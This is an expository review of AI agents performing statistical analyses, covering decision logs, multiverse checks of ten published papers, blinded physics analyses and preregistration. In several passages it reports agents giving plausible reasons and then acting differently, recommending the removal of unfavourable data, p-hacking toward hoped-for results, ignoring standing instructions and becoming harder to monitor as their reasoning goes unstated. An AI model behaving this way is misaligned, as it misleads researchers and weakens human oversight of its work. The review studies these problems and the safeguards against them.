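ForkSCOPE found at least 91% of the 11 decision points in a curated version of that list. But 60% of ForkSCOPE's most common decision points were not in the curated list, including several that appeared in more than half of the analyses. The unlisted decision points included searches for specifications outside the delivered script, which could matter a great deal, and code that suppressed all warnings. Suppressing warnings does not change an estimate, but it can hide signs that a model has failed.

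A list built from code can also miss options, because it contains only what the analysts did. All 150 agents in the stock market experiment used only regular trading hours, so a list built from their scripts would contain no alternative, and a shared habit would look like a settled question. Someone who knows the market could quickly add the missing option to a fixed list. A fixed list also stays the same across studies, which makes results easier to compare.

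It makes sense to use both methods, with people who know the subject listing the main decisions and a search of the code finding what they left out. Balaji and colleagues spent $804 on model calls for the search, or about $3.60 per analysis, more than twice what Miao and colleagues paid for each agent run on a different task. That is a trivial sum for a single important report, but for thousands of routine ones, reading the analyses could cost more than producing them.

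### Judging a run or judging an option

The AI auditor in the experiment by Bertran and colleagues gave each run a single verdict. Balaji and colleagues argue that this is efficient but coarse, since one flawed step can fail an otherwise sound run. They prefer to judge each option separately. If a reviewer objects to one way of filling in missing ratings, the rest of the run can still serve as evidence of how agents handle other decisions.

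Judging options rather than individual decisions also reduces repetition. A reviewer who rejects an option once can find every analysis that used it and compare the reasons the agents gave. The 3,946 decisions in the soccer data grouped into 777 options, about a fifth as many items to judge.

An option can be sound in one analysis and wrong in another. For example, ordinary standard errors may be fine if the agent has first combined each player's games into a single record, but not if it has kept them separate. A reviewer who sees only the label "ordinary standard errors" cannot tell which the agent did. Checking that the parts of an analysis fit together therefore requires reviewing the whole run.

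The two approaches also catch different faults. An auditor with the full trace can spot invented results. ForkSCOPE works from the finished script and report, so it could miss them, because a script can contain reasonable decisions without having produced the numbers in the report.

Reviewers could be swayed by the results, just as analysts could. ForkSCOPE's viewer therefore shows which forks are linked to variation in the outcome, but not whether a particular option raises or lowers the result, so that reviewers can judge each option on its merits before they know its effect. Balaji and colleagues have not yet tested the viewer with outside users, so it is unclear how well this works in practice.

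### What a finished script does not show

Code shows what an analyst did, but usually not why. A comment in the script may give a reason, but the analyst may have written it after seeing the results.

The order of a script is also an unreliable guide to the order in which the agent made its decisions. Balaji and colleagues sorted the decisions by stage, such as cleaning, exploration and modelling, and found that 694 of the 3,723 steps from one decision to the next went back to an earlier stage. But an agent can rewrite a script before submitting it, so a rule at the top of the file may be the last thing it added.

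Abandoned attempts leave an even larger gap. If an agent fits a model, rejects the result and deletes the code, the attempt won't appear in the final script or in anything that ForkSCOPE builds from that script. A full trace would normally preserve it, as would a log of every candidate model like the one Miao and colleagues kept. But both can be very long, and a reader who wants to know why 184 patients are missing should not have to search through hundreds of commands.

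### What a decision log should record

A decision log is a structured record of each decision point, written during the analysis. Fadlallah (2026), in *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference*, proposes much of what it should contain. For each suspected problem in a dataset, the agent records the evidence, the rule it applied, the action it took, the records affected and the source of the information. It keeps the original values so that anyone can reverse a change, and its final summary also lists the repairs it rejected. The agent can change a value, leave it alone, flag it or refer it to a person.

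Fadlallah's framework is for cleaning data before anyone has a hypothesis to test, so it does not cover whether the agent had already seen results. An analysis agent needs that field too. For the extreme wage in the training-course example, a complete entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Drop hourly wages above $40 |
| Records affected | 1 of 12: one of six treated, none of six controls |
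| Alternatives | Keep the value; replace it with 19 |
| Reason | Possible typing error; no payslip in the files to check it against |
| Results already seen | Difference of $8.30 with all records included, p = 0.15 |

The rule has to be exact enough for someone else to apply. "Removed outliers" is too vague, and so is "included patients who could read 70 letters" if the code uses a strict inequality. For a recoding, the entry should give the old and new values, such as 999,996 and "missing".

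The log should break down the count of affected records by group. Here, dropping one person in 12 removes a sixth of the treated group and none of the controls, which the total alone would not show. The log should also point to a list of the affected records so that a reviewer can inspect them and restore any if necessary.

The alternatives an agent lists show that it recognised a choice, and readers can test them. An entry should state whether the agent ran each alternative or only considered it. If the agent lists none, it may have overlooked the choice, and comparing its code with other agents' code could help find the missing alternatives.

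The last field is more informative if it lists the estimates the agent had already seen for each option at that fork. A yes-or-no answer would nearly always be yes, because an agent that works in several rounds has seen some result before almost every later choice. In the example, the entry shows that the agent dropped the 45 after getting an insignificant result with it. This does not prove selective reporting, but it shows the reader which result to ask about.

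The agent should not be the only source for these entries. The software that runs its commands can count the records before and after each step and save every result with a timestamp. A reviewer can then check the log against these counts and saved results.

The reason for a decision is harder to verify. In Fadlallah's experiments, agents with rules for ranking their sources applied fewer unsupported rules, but the evidence they cited for individual decisions was often still a poor match. An agent can also give a sincere-sounding reason and then act differently, as GPT-6-Luna did in the immigration brief for a fictional client.

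Visible reasoning might once have helped to check an agent's explanations of its choices, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without it. An agent may therefore weigh two rules for missing ratings and choose the one that helps its result, while its trace contains only that rule and a plausible reason. The software would still have saved the times, counts and earlier estimates, which are a sounder basis for judging the choice than the agent's explanation.

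## Mapping the alternatives to ten published papers

Logs and code audits record the choices that analysts made, so they miss options that nobody tried. Gao and Xiao therefore had agents list the options first and then run them, a method they call agentic multiverse analysis. In a test on ten published papers, the agents reproduced every paper's main estimate, but the share of alternative specifications that supported the published conclusion ranged from 0 to 78%.

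The papers came from a leading management journal's archive of more than 400 replication packages, the files that researchers deposit so that others can repeat their work. Gao and Xiao picked three while building the framework, drew five at random from a single year and chose two for their topics. Ten papers selected this way can't show how robust the journal's findings are in general. Gao and Xiao identify them only as Papers A to J, to protect the original researchers. The individual assessments are confidential, so outsiders can't check them.

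### One paper, stage by stage

Paper A studies whether a policy that took effect on a single date changed people's later behaviour. It fits one trend to the data before that date and another to the data after it, and treats the jump between the two as the effect of the policy.

The first agent reads the replication package and writes a file with the main claim and the numbers to reproduce. A person reviews this file before anything else runs, because every later specification is compared with that claim. A second agent then rewrites the original analysis, usually in Python or R, and the process stops if the new coefficients differ from the published ones by more than 15%. For Paper A, the estimates and standard errors matched the published ones to every reported digit.

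The next agent lists the plausible options at each fork, including ones it suspects are wrong, and must link each option to a variable or file in the package. It found 138 to 266 options per paper, across 10 to 28 forks.

A separate agent grades each option as valid, questionable or invalid. A valid option must measure what the claim is about, use statistics that suit the study design and not duplicate another option. The agent applies the same standard to the original researchers' choices. It also decides how to calculate p-values. It does all this before any alternative has produced an estimate, which helps prevent it from favouring an option for its result. It could still be influenced by results, because it knows the published one and may run small checks on the data.

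In Paper A, the agent rejected the published set of control variables because several of them recorded things that happened after the policy began. Adjusting for such variables can remove part of the policy's effect. For example, if a policy makes people work longer hours, and longer hours raise their pay, then comparing people who work equal hours hides some of the rise in pay. The agent also found that two of the controls jumped at the policy date, which would happen if the policy had affected them. This evidence is weak because the p-values were 0.046 and 0.048, especially if the agent tested several controls, so the timing is a better reason to reject the set.

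There are too many combinations of options to run them all, so the grading agent picks the four to eight forks it considers most consequential, combines their options in every possible way, and fixes the other forks at a valid default. For Paper A, this produced 216 specifications, which varied the sample, the definition of the outcome, the length of time around the policy date, the shape of the trends and the weight given to observations near the date. Another agent wrote a script to run them. If a specification could not run, the script had to record the failure instead of substituting a similar specification.

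Gao and Xiao summarise the results with three rates:

- The sign-consistency rate is the share of specifications whose estimate has the same sign as the published one. For Paper A it was 100%.
- The survival rate is the share that have the published sign and also a p-value below 0.05, calculated by the method chosen in advance. For Paper A it was 30%.
- The invalidation rate applies to a single fork. It is the gap between the highest and lowest survival rates among the fork's options. With the published definition of the outcome, 58% of Paper A's specifications survived, compared with 2% under the alternative definition, so this fork had an invalidation rate of 56 percentage points.

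The typical estimate for Paper A was about half the published one. The direction of the effect appears robust but its size exaggerated, and its statistical significance depends mainly on how the analyst defines the outcome.

### Why no agent checks its own work

An agent that both lists and grades options could leave out those it would grade poorly without anyone noticing. An agent that reviews its own script may check what the script was meant to do instead of what it does. Gao and Xiao also had in mind the earlier experiment with 150 agents, where agents that read one another's reports mostly copied them. In the new framework, each agent has one task and leaves a file that another agent or a program can check. An agent's statement that it has finished does not count as evidence, and a failed check stops the process.

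The code reviewer compares the script with the graded options and the raw data, and recalculates three specifications chosen at random. Across the ten papers, reviewers found five errors serious enough to make the results untrustworthy and 41 other major problems. The agents that wrote the code fixed each one or rebutted it in writing.

In one of these errors, an agent wrongly labelled a shuffling procedure a randomisation test. A randomisation test is valid only if it shuffles the treatment in the same way the treatment was assigned. If a policy applied to whole states, for example, the test has to shuffle it across states rather than individual people.

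In the assessment of Paper A, another agent built a placebo test that the true effect contaminated. A placebo test looks for an effect where there should be none, such as at a date when no policy began. To judge whether the paper's 216 estimates could be due to chance, the agents recalculated them at false policy dates, but many of these dates were so close to the real one that the period under study included the real jump. The placebo results therefore contained the effect, which made the real result look less unusual. Moving the false dates further away lowered the p-value for the median estimate from about 0.1 to 0.035. The correction was sound, but the reviewer could see the grid's results, so this decision lacked the protection that the grading stage had.

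All the checking agents ran on Claude Opus 5, and the agents that reproduced results, wrote code and assembled reports ran on Claude Fable 5. Both models come from the same company, so they may have the same blind spots. Review was useful, since it found 46 problems, but Gao and Xiao did not plant errors to measure how many the reviewers would miss, so it is unknown whether review was sufficient.

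### Survival in ten papers

The agents listed 1,857 options and graded 952 as valid, 624 as questionable and 281 as invalid. They used these to build grids with a total of 1,755 specifications. The median agent time per paper was 3.2 hours, and the median cost was $56.

| Paper | Specifications | Same sign as published | Survived | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% | Definition of the outcome |
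| B | 243 | 72% | 9% | Clustering of standard errors |
| C | 176 | 95% | 3% | Clustering of standard errors |
| D, first outcome | 96 | 99% | 78% | Held under most options |
| D, second outcome | 96 | 40% | 7% | Outcome known only for a selected group |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% | Comparison with units already treated |
| F, main analysis | 96 | 100% | 67% | Held with the original form of the model |
| F, second analysis | 74 | 68% | 20% | Form of the model |
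| G | 110 | 95% | 17% | Cleaning rule and method for p-values |
| H | 180 | 77% | 0% | Method for p-values |
| I | 168 | 64% | 10% | Trend that began before the treatment |
| J | 192 | 93% | 47% | Apparent effect before the treatment |

The published effect usually kept its direction but often lost statistical significance. In Paper C, the treatment applied to whole areas, but the original researchers had clustered their standard errors at a finer level. Clustering by area raised the p-value of their specification from below 0.001 to 0.150 without changing the estimate.

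A low survival rate can come from smaller samples rather than a fragile finding. An option that halves the sample makes the standard error about 41% larger, which is enough to raise a p-value from 0.02 to 0.10 even if the estimate stays the same. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that the survival rate cannot separate this loss of precision from real sensitivity to the choice.

### Preparation choices that changed the conclusion

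Paper D's interpretation relied on a subsample defined by a choice that people made after the policy began. A policy can change who makes such a choice, and so create an apparent effect. Suppose 100 shops have a paid plan, half of them selling $10,000 a month and half $20,000. A new policy leaves every shop's sales unchanged but leads 40 of the smaller shops to cancel the plan. An analyst who looks only at shops on the plan will see average sales rise from $15,000 to about $18,300. Paper D's restriction also removed nearly all observations of the treated group after the policy. The grading agent rated the subsample invalid, and the published estimate for the second outcome was not significant in the full sample.

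The choice of comparison group reversed the sign in Paper E. Units received the treatment at different times, and the published model compared some of them with units that had already been treated. This biases the estimate when the effect grows over time. If a programme adds one point in a town that has just joined and two more points in a town that joined earlier, the estimated effect is minus one point, even though both towns benefited. When the agents left out such comparisons, 78% of the estimates had the opposite sign to the published one, though only one of them was statistically significant.

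Paper G shows that a result's significance can depend on a cleaning rule. The agents found a problem in how the original researchers had built the sample and identified several defensible corrections. The published p-value was 0.033, calculated with a resampling method for data that contain few independent groups. The corrections raised it to between 0.051 and 0.098. With ordinary clustered standard errors, the corrected p-values ranged from 0.020 to 0.047, so every version would have counted as significant. P-values of 0.033 and 0.051 reflect nearly the same strength of evidence, but the survival rate counts the first as a success and the second as a failure. Reporting only "p = 0.033" hides how close the result is to the threshold.

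In Paper J, the original researchers weighted the control observations to make them resemble the treated ones, and one observation ended up with nearly all the weight. If one of 501 controls had 95% of the weight and the others shared the rest equally, the control group would be about as informative as 1.1 equally weighted observations. Limiting the weights reduced the estimate to 70–90% of its original size, so this was not the paper's worst problem.

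A placebo test on Paper J was more damaging. The paper's conclusion held in 91 of 192 specifications, but 90 of those also found an "effect" before the treatment had happened, so the treated and control units must already have differed. The approach that did best on the placebo test compared each unit with itself over time and found an effect close to zero (p = 0.76). A conclusion can therefore hold in almost half of a grid because most of the specifications share a flaw.

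### Choices that the papers did not discuss

For each paper, an agent searched the published text for discussion of the three to six forks that most threatened the conclusion. Many of these forks received little or no discussion, including the cleaning rule, the selected subsample and the comparison with units already treated.

In five papers, the original researchers explicitly claimed something that their own data contradicted. Three teams claimed that a particular choice made no real difference. One wrote that clustering at the level of treatment did not change its results, but doing so made every main result statistically insignificant. Another reported similar results without some of the treated groups, but the estimate fell to about zero when the agents excluded them. The third team's claim was about the definition of an outcome. The other two papers had problems with diagnostic checks.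 One team called its check harmless although the output of its own code showed otherwise, and the other published a diagnostic table that did not match the sample its main analysis produced.

The agents also found a test that appeared in an earlier public version of one paper but not in the final one. The test showed no effect when they reran it. Its omission is consistent with selective reporting, but a reviewer or editor could also have asked for the cut.

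When researchers had explained a choice, the assessment often supported it. For example, Paper F argued for a particular form of model, and its main result held in every specification that used that form. This does not prove that explaining a choice makes it sounder, because researchers may examine several choices and keep only those that hold up well enough to defend. The agent also worked from the closest version of each paper it could obtain, so it may have missed an explanation in an appendix.

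### Similar specifications as separate votes

Andrew Gelman, who helped introduce multiverse analysis, has since warned against expecting too much from it. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman describe an "illusion of probability", in which people assume that the most common result in a grid is most likely to be right. A result may be common only because someone listed many versions of the option that produces it.

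Paper A's survival rate of 30% is roughly the average of 58% and 2%, because the two outcome definitions appear in about equally many specifications. If the agent had listed two more versions of the alternative definition, each with 2% survival, the overall rate would have dropped to 16% with hardly any new evidence. Short and colleagues add that specifications that share influential options may analyse almost the same data. Two outlier rules that remove the same three people will always give the same result, which a reader could mistake for robustness. Short and colleagues recommend measuring and reporting how similar the prepared datasets are.

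Gao and Xiao acknowledge that their survival rate counts each specification once, however closely it resembles the others. For Paper A they removed exact duplicates, which left 191 distinct estimates, but near-duplicates remain. The invalidation rate is less affected by near-duplicates because it compares the options at one fork. Adding more specifications with 2% survival would not change the gap between 58% and 2%.

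A reader could also ignore the counts and treat every result in the grid as possible. This avoids counting results as votes, but a single unsound specification can then widen the range of possible answers, so accurate grading matters much more.

### Different questions in one grid

A grid that mixes estimands can hide a real effect. In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) simulated 300 people in whom inflammation directly increased depression, with a standardised effect of 0.20. Four biological markers measured inflammation imperfectly, one of them very badly, and each marker had three artificial extreme values. They analysed the data with every combination of 19 ways of using the markers, 16 sets of control variables and four ways of handling outliers, which gave 1,216 specifications. The median estimate was 0.01, and only 27% of the estimates were significant,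 some in the wrong direction. A reader would probably conclude that inflammation had no reliable effect.

They then repeated the analysis with only the options they had reason to consider interchangeable. A combination of markers measures inflammation better than any single one, so they kept two combinations. They rejected keeping all outliers because laboratory errors are expected in such data. The three remaining outlier rules left between 283 and 289 people, so the choice among them was arbitrary.

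The control variables were harder to choose because fatigue could play two roles. If inflammation and depression both cause fatigue, adjusting for it distorts the relationship between them. If inflammation causes fatigue, which then causes depression, an analyst who wants only the direct effect has to adjust for it. The data fit both accounts equally well, so Del Giudice and Gangestad made two grids of six specifications each. Without fatigue, all six estimates were positive and significant, with a median of 0.15. With fatigue, they ranged from −0.04 to 0.01 and none was significant. The two grids show that the answer depends on the causal role of fatigue and hardly at all on the outlier rule, which is much more useful to know than a median of 0.01.

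If each of five forks has one sound option and one unsound one, only one of the 32 specifications is sound throughout. But Del Giudice and Gangestad knew which markers were poor and which account of fatigue was true because they had created the data themselves. With real data, people disagree about such things, and narrowing the grid first may exclude by assumption the disagreement that the grid was meant to reveal.

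Rohrer and colleagues worry that every researcher may end up with a personal multiverse. They cite two teams that ran specification curve analyses on the same datasets about teenagers' technology use and well-being. One team concluded that any association was small, while the other looked specifically at girls and social media and found a substantial negative association.

Gao and Xiao's grading rules address part of this problem, since an option that changes the estimand gets a separate label and does not count toward survival, but someone still has to decide which options change it. The grading agent treated Paper A's two outcome definitions as measures of the same thing. If a specialist decided that the alternative measured something else, the survival rate would be 58% instead of 30%.

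Changing the sample even slightly can also change the estimand. Prallon (2026), in *How Robust are Robustness Checks?*, proposes measuring the difference instead of assuming it is zero. Her "robustness radius" estimates how far the estimands of the alternative regressions lie from that of the main regression, accounting for sampling error and the correlation between regressions. For Paper G, such a measure would be more informative than a count of p-values on either side of 0.05.

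Rohrer and colleagues consider mixed estimands acceptable when the grid is used to critique a study, as long as the original researchers might plausibly have tried those analyses. Mixed estimands are a serious problem when the grid is used to estimate the effect itself. The ten assessments work well as critiques, but their survival rates are a poor guide to whether an effect exists.

### A second model's map

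Gao and Xiao repeated all ten assessments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, without showing it the first results. The grades from the two runs were the same for 221 of 334 matched options, or 66%. Agreement was 74% for options about how to estimate an effect, but only 60% for options about what to measure and on whom, such as outcomes, samples and comparison groups. Most data preparation falls into the second category. The 66% overstates agreement because it leaves out options that only one model proposed.

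One missing fork, an adjustment for earlier trends, had a large effect on Paper I. Its treated group had already been changing faster than its comparison group before the treatment began. Suppose the treated group gains three points a year, the comparison group gains one, and the treatment has no effect. After two years the gap between them will still have grown by four points, and an analysis that ignores the earlier trend will attribute all four to the treatment. In the first run, which adjusted for the trend in every specification, 10% of specifications survived, compared with 46% in the second run, which never listed the adjustment.

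An invalidation rate only covers forks where the grid includes at least two options, so it could not have revealed this fork in either run. Every analysis in the first grid included the adjustment, and none in the second did. A reader with only one of the maps would not have known how much the choice mattered. Gao and Xiao recommend combining lists of forks from several models, which should help with such omissions.

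Combining lists would not resolve disputes about how to calculate p-values. These disputes changed the survival rate from 30% to 0% for Paper A, from 78% to 0% for the first outcome of Paper D, and from 0% to 38% for Paper H. The 78% rate, the highest in the study, fell to 0% because the second model judged that the policy could apply to too few units for an informative p-value. GPT-6 Astra, which regraded the options for four of the papers, reached the same conclusion about Paper D and also approved no p-value for Paper A.

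The two runs gave the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. Paper J was one of the six because both runs ended with an effect close to zero, even though its survival rate was 47% in the first run and 0% in the second. The verdicts are therefore more stable than the rates, but more open to interpretation.

Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Making Uncertainty Visible* that choosing which forks to include is itself a researcher degree of freedom. They also want researchers to report the combinations that fail to run. In the second assessment of Paper E, 128 of the 192 planned specifications failed to run, so its survival rate of 0% is based on the other 64.

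Nobody has yet measured how often the framework raises a false alarm. Gao and Xiao suggest testing it on findings known to be robust, on null results and on studies with planted weaknesses. Until someone does, a low survival rate is a reason to examine the forks behind it, and a specialist may still conclude that the original researchers chose correctly.

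## Fixing the choices before the result is seen

The agent that graded options for the ten management papers did so before any alternative had produced an estimate, but it already knew the published result. Particle physicists usually go further by hiding the decisive data from themselves until they have settled the analysis. They call this blinding, and they call looking at the result afterwards unblinding. Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) built this routine into a workflow for AI agents in *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*.

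### Selecting collisions blind

The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. For each analysis, they received a short request and the location of archived data from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. One request was to measure how often the Higgs boson decays into two tau particles. The answer is a signal strength, which is the observed rate divided by the rate that the accepted theory predicts. A value of 1 matches the theory, and a value of 0 means there were no such decays.

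Each record describes one collision, or event. Most events come from other processes that look similar, so the agent must choose which to keep. This step, which physicists call event selection, is a sample restriction, like leaving out part-time workers. Among other rules, the agent required a muon above a minimum momentum and a possible tau with the opposite charge. This left 27,240 events, which it sorted into three categories. The most promising category had only 71 events, so a slightly different threshold could noticeably change that category's result.

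The workflow hides the signal region, the part of the data where the decays would show up:

1. The agent surveys published analyses, proposes an event selection and defines the signal region.
2. It builds the selection and estimates the background, meaning the similar-looking events from other processes, without the real data in the signal region.
3. It runs the full statistical fit on artificial data that match the theory.
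4. It runs the fit on a random 10% of the real signal region, to catch technical failures.
5. A person reads a summary and approves, requests changes or stops the analysis.
6. After approval, the agent runs the fit on all the data.

Other agents review the work at each stage. One sees only the original request and the work, and another checks the work against the workflow's written standards. An arbiter combines their findings, and the analysis cannot advance until the agent has fixed every serious problem. All these agents use the same model, so they may overlook the same mistakes.

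### Why a blind rule cannot favour the result

Suppose an agent must choose between a loose and a strict threshold, with these invented numbers:

| Threshold | Expected background | Expected signal | Observed events | Excess over background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 100 | 10 | 112 | 12 |
| Strict | 80 | 8 | 98 | 18 |

Chance typically moves a count by about its square root. The excess is therefore 1.2 times the usual fluctuation with the loose threshold (12/√100) and 2.0 times with the strict one (18/√80). An agent that sees the observed events could choose the strict threshold because it gives the more striking result. A blind agent, which has only the expected counts, would choose the loose threshold because the expected signal is 1.0 times the usual fluctuation with the loose threshold and 0.9 times with the strict one.

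The same reasoning applies to any rule. If there is no real effect, a valid test with the strict threshold gives a false positive in 500 of 10,000 datasets. Suppose a blind agent uses that threshold in half of the datasets. Because its choice is unrelated to which datasets give false positives, it will get about 250 in 5,000, which is still 5%. The agent in the minimum-wage example, which favoured teenagers when their result looked strong, got 487.5 in 5,000, or 9.75%.

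This works only if the analyst can't infer the result from the visible data. In the training-course example, an analyst could hide the column that shows who took the course before deciding what to do with the wage of 45. If the organisers assigned places at random and the course had no effect, the analyst can't tell from the wages alone which rule would produce a significant difference.

A rule chosen before the result is seen can still be wrong. In another analysis, an agent measured the width of the Z boson, a quantity related to its lifetime, and got a value 3.4 standard errors below the published one. In its report, the agent attributed the gap to not fully correcting for the event selection, which kept different shares of events at different collision energies.

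### A correction after unblinding

Moreno and colleagues present six analyses, each taking roughly ten hours. Eight of the nine numbers with published counterparts were within two standard errors of the published values. Some of this agreement is weak evidence because the agents' uncertainties were large. For example, the Higgs result was 1.20 ± 1.13, compared with 1.01 ± 0.41 in the published analysis.

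The agent revised its first Higgs result. Its first fit to the full data gave 0.34 ± 1.20. That fit used an arbitrary uncertainty of 35% for one background, although the agent had already measured this background in a separate part of the data. When it used the measurement, the fitted value rose to 1.20. The correction is easy to defend, but the agent made it after seeing a disappointing number, and might not have looked for a fault if the first fit had given 1.05. Both results are well within one standard error of 1, so the conclusion hardly changes. Moreno and colleagues disclose the first result, but the agents' short paper on the measurement gives only the second.

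The blinding had other gaps. It relied on a standing instruction not to open the signal region, and Moreno and colleagues note that agents tend to ignore instructions buried in a long context. A change requested after seeing the 10% sample is also not completely blind, because for a simple average, the result from a random tenth of the data has a correlation of about 0.32 (√0.1) with the full result.

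Hiding the data also does not hide information a model already has, such as the published Higgs value. *Epistemic Blinding* (2026) tests a partial remedy, hiding the names of the things under study. When a model ranked possible cancer drug targets without their names, 16% of its top 20 changed, and it recovered the validated targets as well as it did with them.

Moreno and colleagues did not check every analysis to the standard of their own publications, and they ran the Higgs analysis only once per model. When Claude Fable 5 replaced Opus 4.8, the signal strength came out negative, although the uncertainty was again large. The agents also often noted problems in their reports that they had not fixed.

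### Why a time stamp is weak evidence

Preregistration means filing a time-stamped plan, usually in a public registry, before collecting data. A clinical trial plan filed before the first patient enrols cannot have been fitted to the results, because no results exist yet. An analysis agent usually works with existing data, so the time stamp cannot rule out that other analyses were tried before the plan was filed.

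For example, a user could run an agent on the wage data at 9:00 and see p = 0.15 with the $45 wage included and p = 0.02 without it. At 9:20 the user files a plan to exclude wages above $40, and at 9:30 the agent carries it out. The "confirmatory" result is certain to be p = 0.02, because the data and the code are the same as before.

People could always cheat in this way, but *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026), which covers the use of an agent in product experiments, notes that analysts' time used to limit such searches and no longer does. In several sessions, the agent itself recommended techniques such as removing the readings from unfavourable days.

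Software can make a plan harder to change. *CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for brain-imaging studies in which an agent writes a plan specifying the quantity to be estimated, the datasets, the control variables and the criteria for success. Before reading any outcome data, the system locks the plan and computes a hash, a short code that would change if anyone edited the text. Fixed programs then run the analysis and decide whether the agent may report the finding.

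The system accepted at most 3% of 150 deliberately flawed claims, compared with 23% to 38% for four other methods. Part of this advantage comes from the test's design, because the flaws violate the requirements that the system checks. The system's strictest setting also rejected 59% of the claims that the literature supports, mostly because they failed to replicate in a second dataset. A hash proves only that nobody changed the plan after it was hashed, so someone could still have analysed the same brain scans beforehand.

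### Preregistering for the next model

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to make a plan precede its data again. It applies to studies in which a language model produces the data, for instance by labelling thousands of texts. A researcher can reword the prompt until the labels support a hypothesis, but cannot do this with a model that nobody has released yet. The procedure is:

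1. Develop the prompt and the analysis on current models.
2. File a plan that fixes the prompt, settings, texts, statistical test and rules for invalid answers, and defines which future models are eligible.
3. Wait for the first eligible model to come out.
4. Run the plan on that model and report the result.

The new model's answers must be unknown when the researcher files the plan. The definition of an eligible model must also be precise enough for an outsider to apply, or the researcher could skip a model that gave an unwanted answer.

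Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, and the researchers assumed that none were. In the other, models judged from food diaries which of two consecutive days had fewer calories. Across the full dataset, the second day had fewer calories half of the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. One prompt included a hint that people might have switched to healthier food on the second day.

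A combination counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated, or rated the second day lower in at least 53% of the diary pairs. On the next model, 17 of the 23 review hacks (74%) and 32 of the 44 diary hacks (73%) failed. Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own test in March 2026. Six of the seven combinations that had worked on the latest model at the time failed on the next one, which was released six days after they registered the plan. With only seven cases, the true failure rate could plausibly be from about 49% to 97%.

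The diary threshold is low for a sample of 100. A model that guessed at random would reach 53% about 31% of the time, so a hack that worked by pure luck would fail on the next model about 69% of the time. The observed failure rate of 73% is close to that, so it is only weak evidence that deliberately manipulative prompts fail to transfer. It does show that a lucky result often disappears when someone tries to reproduce it.

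The procedure had few other drawbacks. It detected real effects about as often as a second measurement with the same model, and the median wait for a new model was about ten days. But waiting for a new model is not enough without a plan, because four of the six models released after the preregistration could still be hacked with at least one combination. Filing many plans would also defeat the purpose. If five hacks each had an independent 27% chance of working on the next model, at least one would work 79% of the time.

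The method does not suit an agent that analyses a fixed table of numbers. A newer model running the same script on the wage data will drop the same 45 and get 0.02 again. A plan for that kind of study needs new records, such as the next wave of a survey.

### What a plan has to fix

A plan for an agent has to cover more than a plan for a human analyst. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists the researcher degrees of freedom in studies that use agents as experimental subjects. Many of them also apply when the agent is the analyst:

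| Choice | What to fix in advance | What a researcher could otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact identifier and access date | Switch models after a disappointing result |
| Prompt | Full text, including system instructions | Reword it until the result appears |
| Number of runs | How many, and how to combine them | Stop at, or report, the best run |
| Exclusions | Which runs and records to drop | Remove those that weaken the result |
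| Retries | Which failures to repeat, and how often | Rerun only the unwelcome answers |

Vaccaro uses 2,430 specifications of one experiment to show how much such choices can matter. The experiment tested for anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates toward it. The models showed strong anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse, depending on the specification.

Vaccaro also wants researchers to disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts and models they tried. Someone who tested 15 prompts before registering a plan may have done nothing wrong, but readers should know that the registered prompt could be the one that gave the desired pattern. Researchers can still lie about this, so complete logs make the disclosure more convincing.

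Even a plan that fixes all five rows can leave data preparation open. "Exclude implausible wages" would allow an agent to keep the 45 or drop it, so the result could be either 0.15 or 0.02. The research blog Data Colada argues that p-hacking is inevitable when a researcher hopes for a particular result, the right analysis is ambiguous and the plan is imperfect. When Alizadeh and colleagues asked Claude Code to look for support, it found support in at least ten of the 12 runs without a decision rule, compared with two of the nine runs without a rule under ordinary instructions.

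### When the data do not fit the plan

A very precise plan can be too rigid, because nobody can foresee everything in a file. An analyst who plans to adjust for household income may not know that the file uses 999,996 to mean "no answer". Following the plan literally would produce nonsense, so someone has to use judgement after seeing the data.

Some of this judgement can go into the plan as conditional rules, such as "keep a wage above $40 only if a payslip confirms it". For other problems, the analyst can depart from the plan openly, reporting the planned result, the new result and the reason for the change. A decision log can record when the problem was found. Readers can then judge the change, although they can't be sure the analyst would have made it if the planned result had been more welcome.

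A holdout sample offers a stronger check. The analyst sets some data aside, settles every choice using the rest, and then runs the final analysis once on the untouched data. Wei and colleagues combine this with declared changes. Their system rejected a claim that older people have larger ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, because the plan did not adjust for the version of the software that had processed the scans. The original rejection stood, but two revised plans that added the software version succeeded on the holdout data. Of all the revisions tested on holdout data, only 17% succeeded.

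In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (2026) used a holdout after a much larger search. Claude Code ran three independent searches for better ways to combine economists' forecasts of euro-area growth, trying 661 versions in all. Shin assembled the holdout data, covering 2017 to 2025, only after the searches had ended. Typical errors in the table are scaled so that a simple average of the forecasts has an error of 1, and lower is better.

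| Search | Versions tried | Error on search data | Error on holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 228 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 201 | 0.81 | 1.09 |

All three methods performed better during the search than afterwards, when the third did worse than the simple average. The other two still beat the average, but not by a statistically significant margin, since 36 quarters are few for such a test. Shin also warns that the model's training data may have included information about those years.

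Setting aside a third of the records as a holdout raises the standard error of the main analysis by about 22%. The holdout also works only once, because if an analyst sees a poor score and resumes the search, the holdout becomes part of the search data. If a search has already used all the data, the rerun correction by Gunsilius and colleagues may be the better option. A holdout drawn from the same file has the same faults as the rest of the data. If the code treats 999,996 as an income, it will make the same mistake in both parts, so the two results may agree perfectly despite the error.
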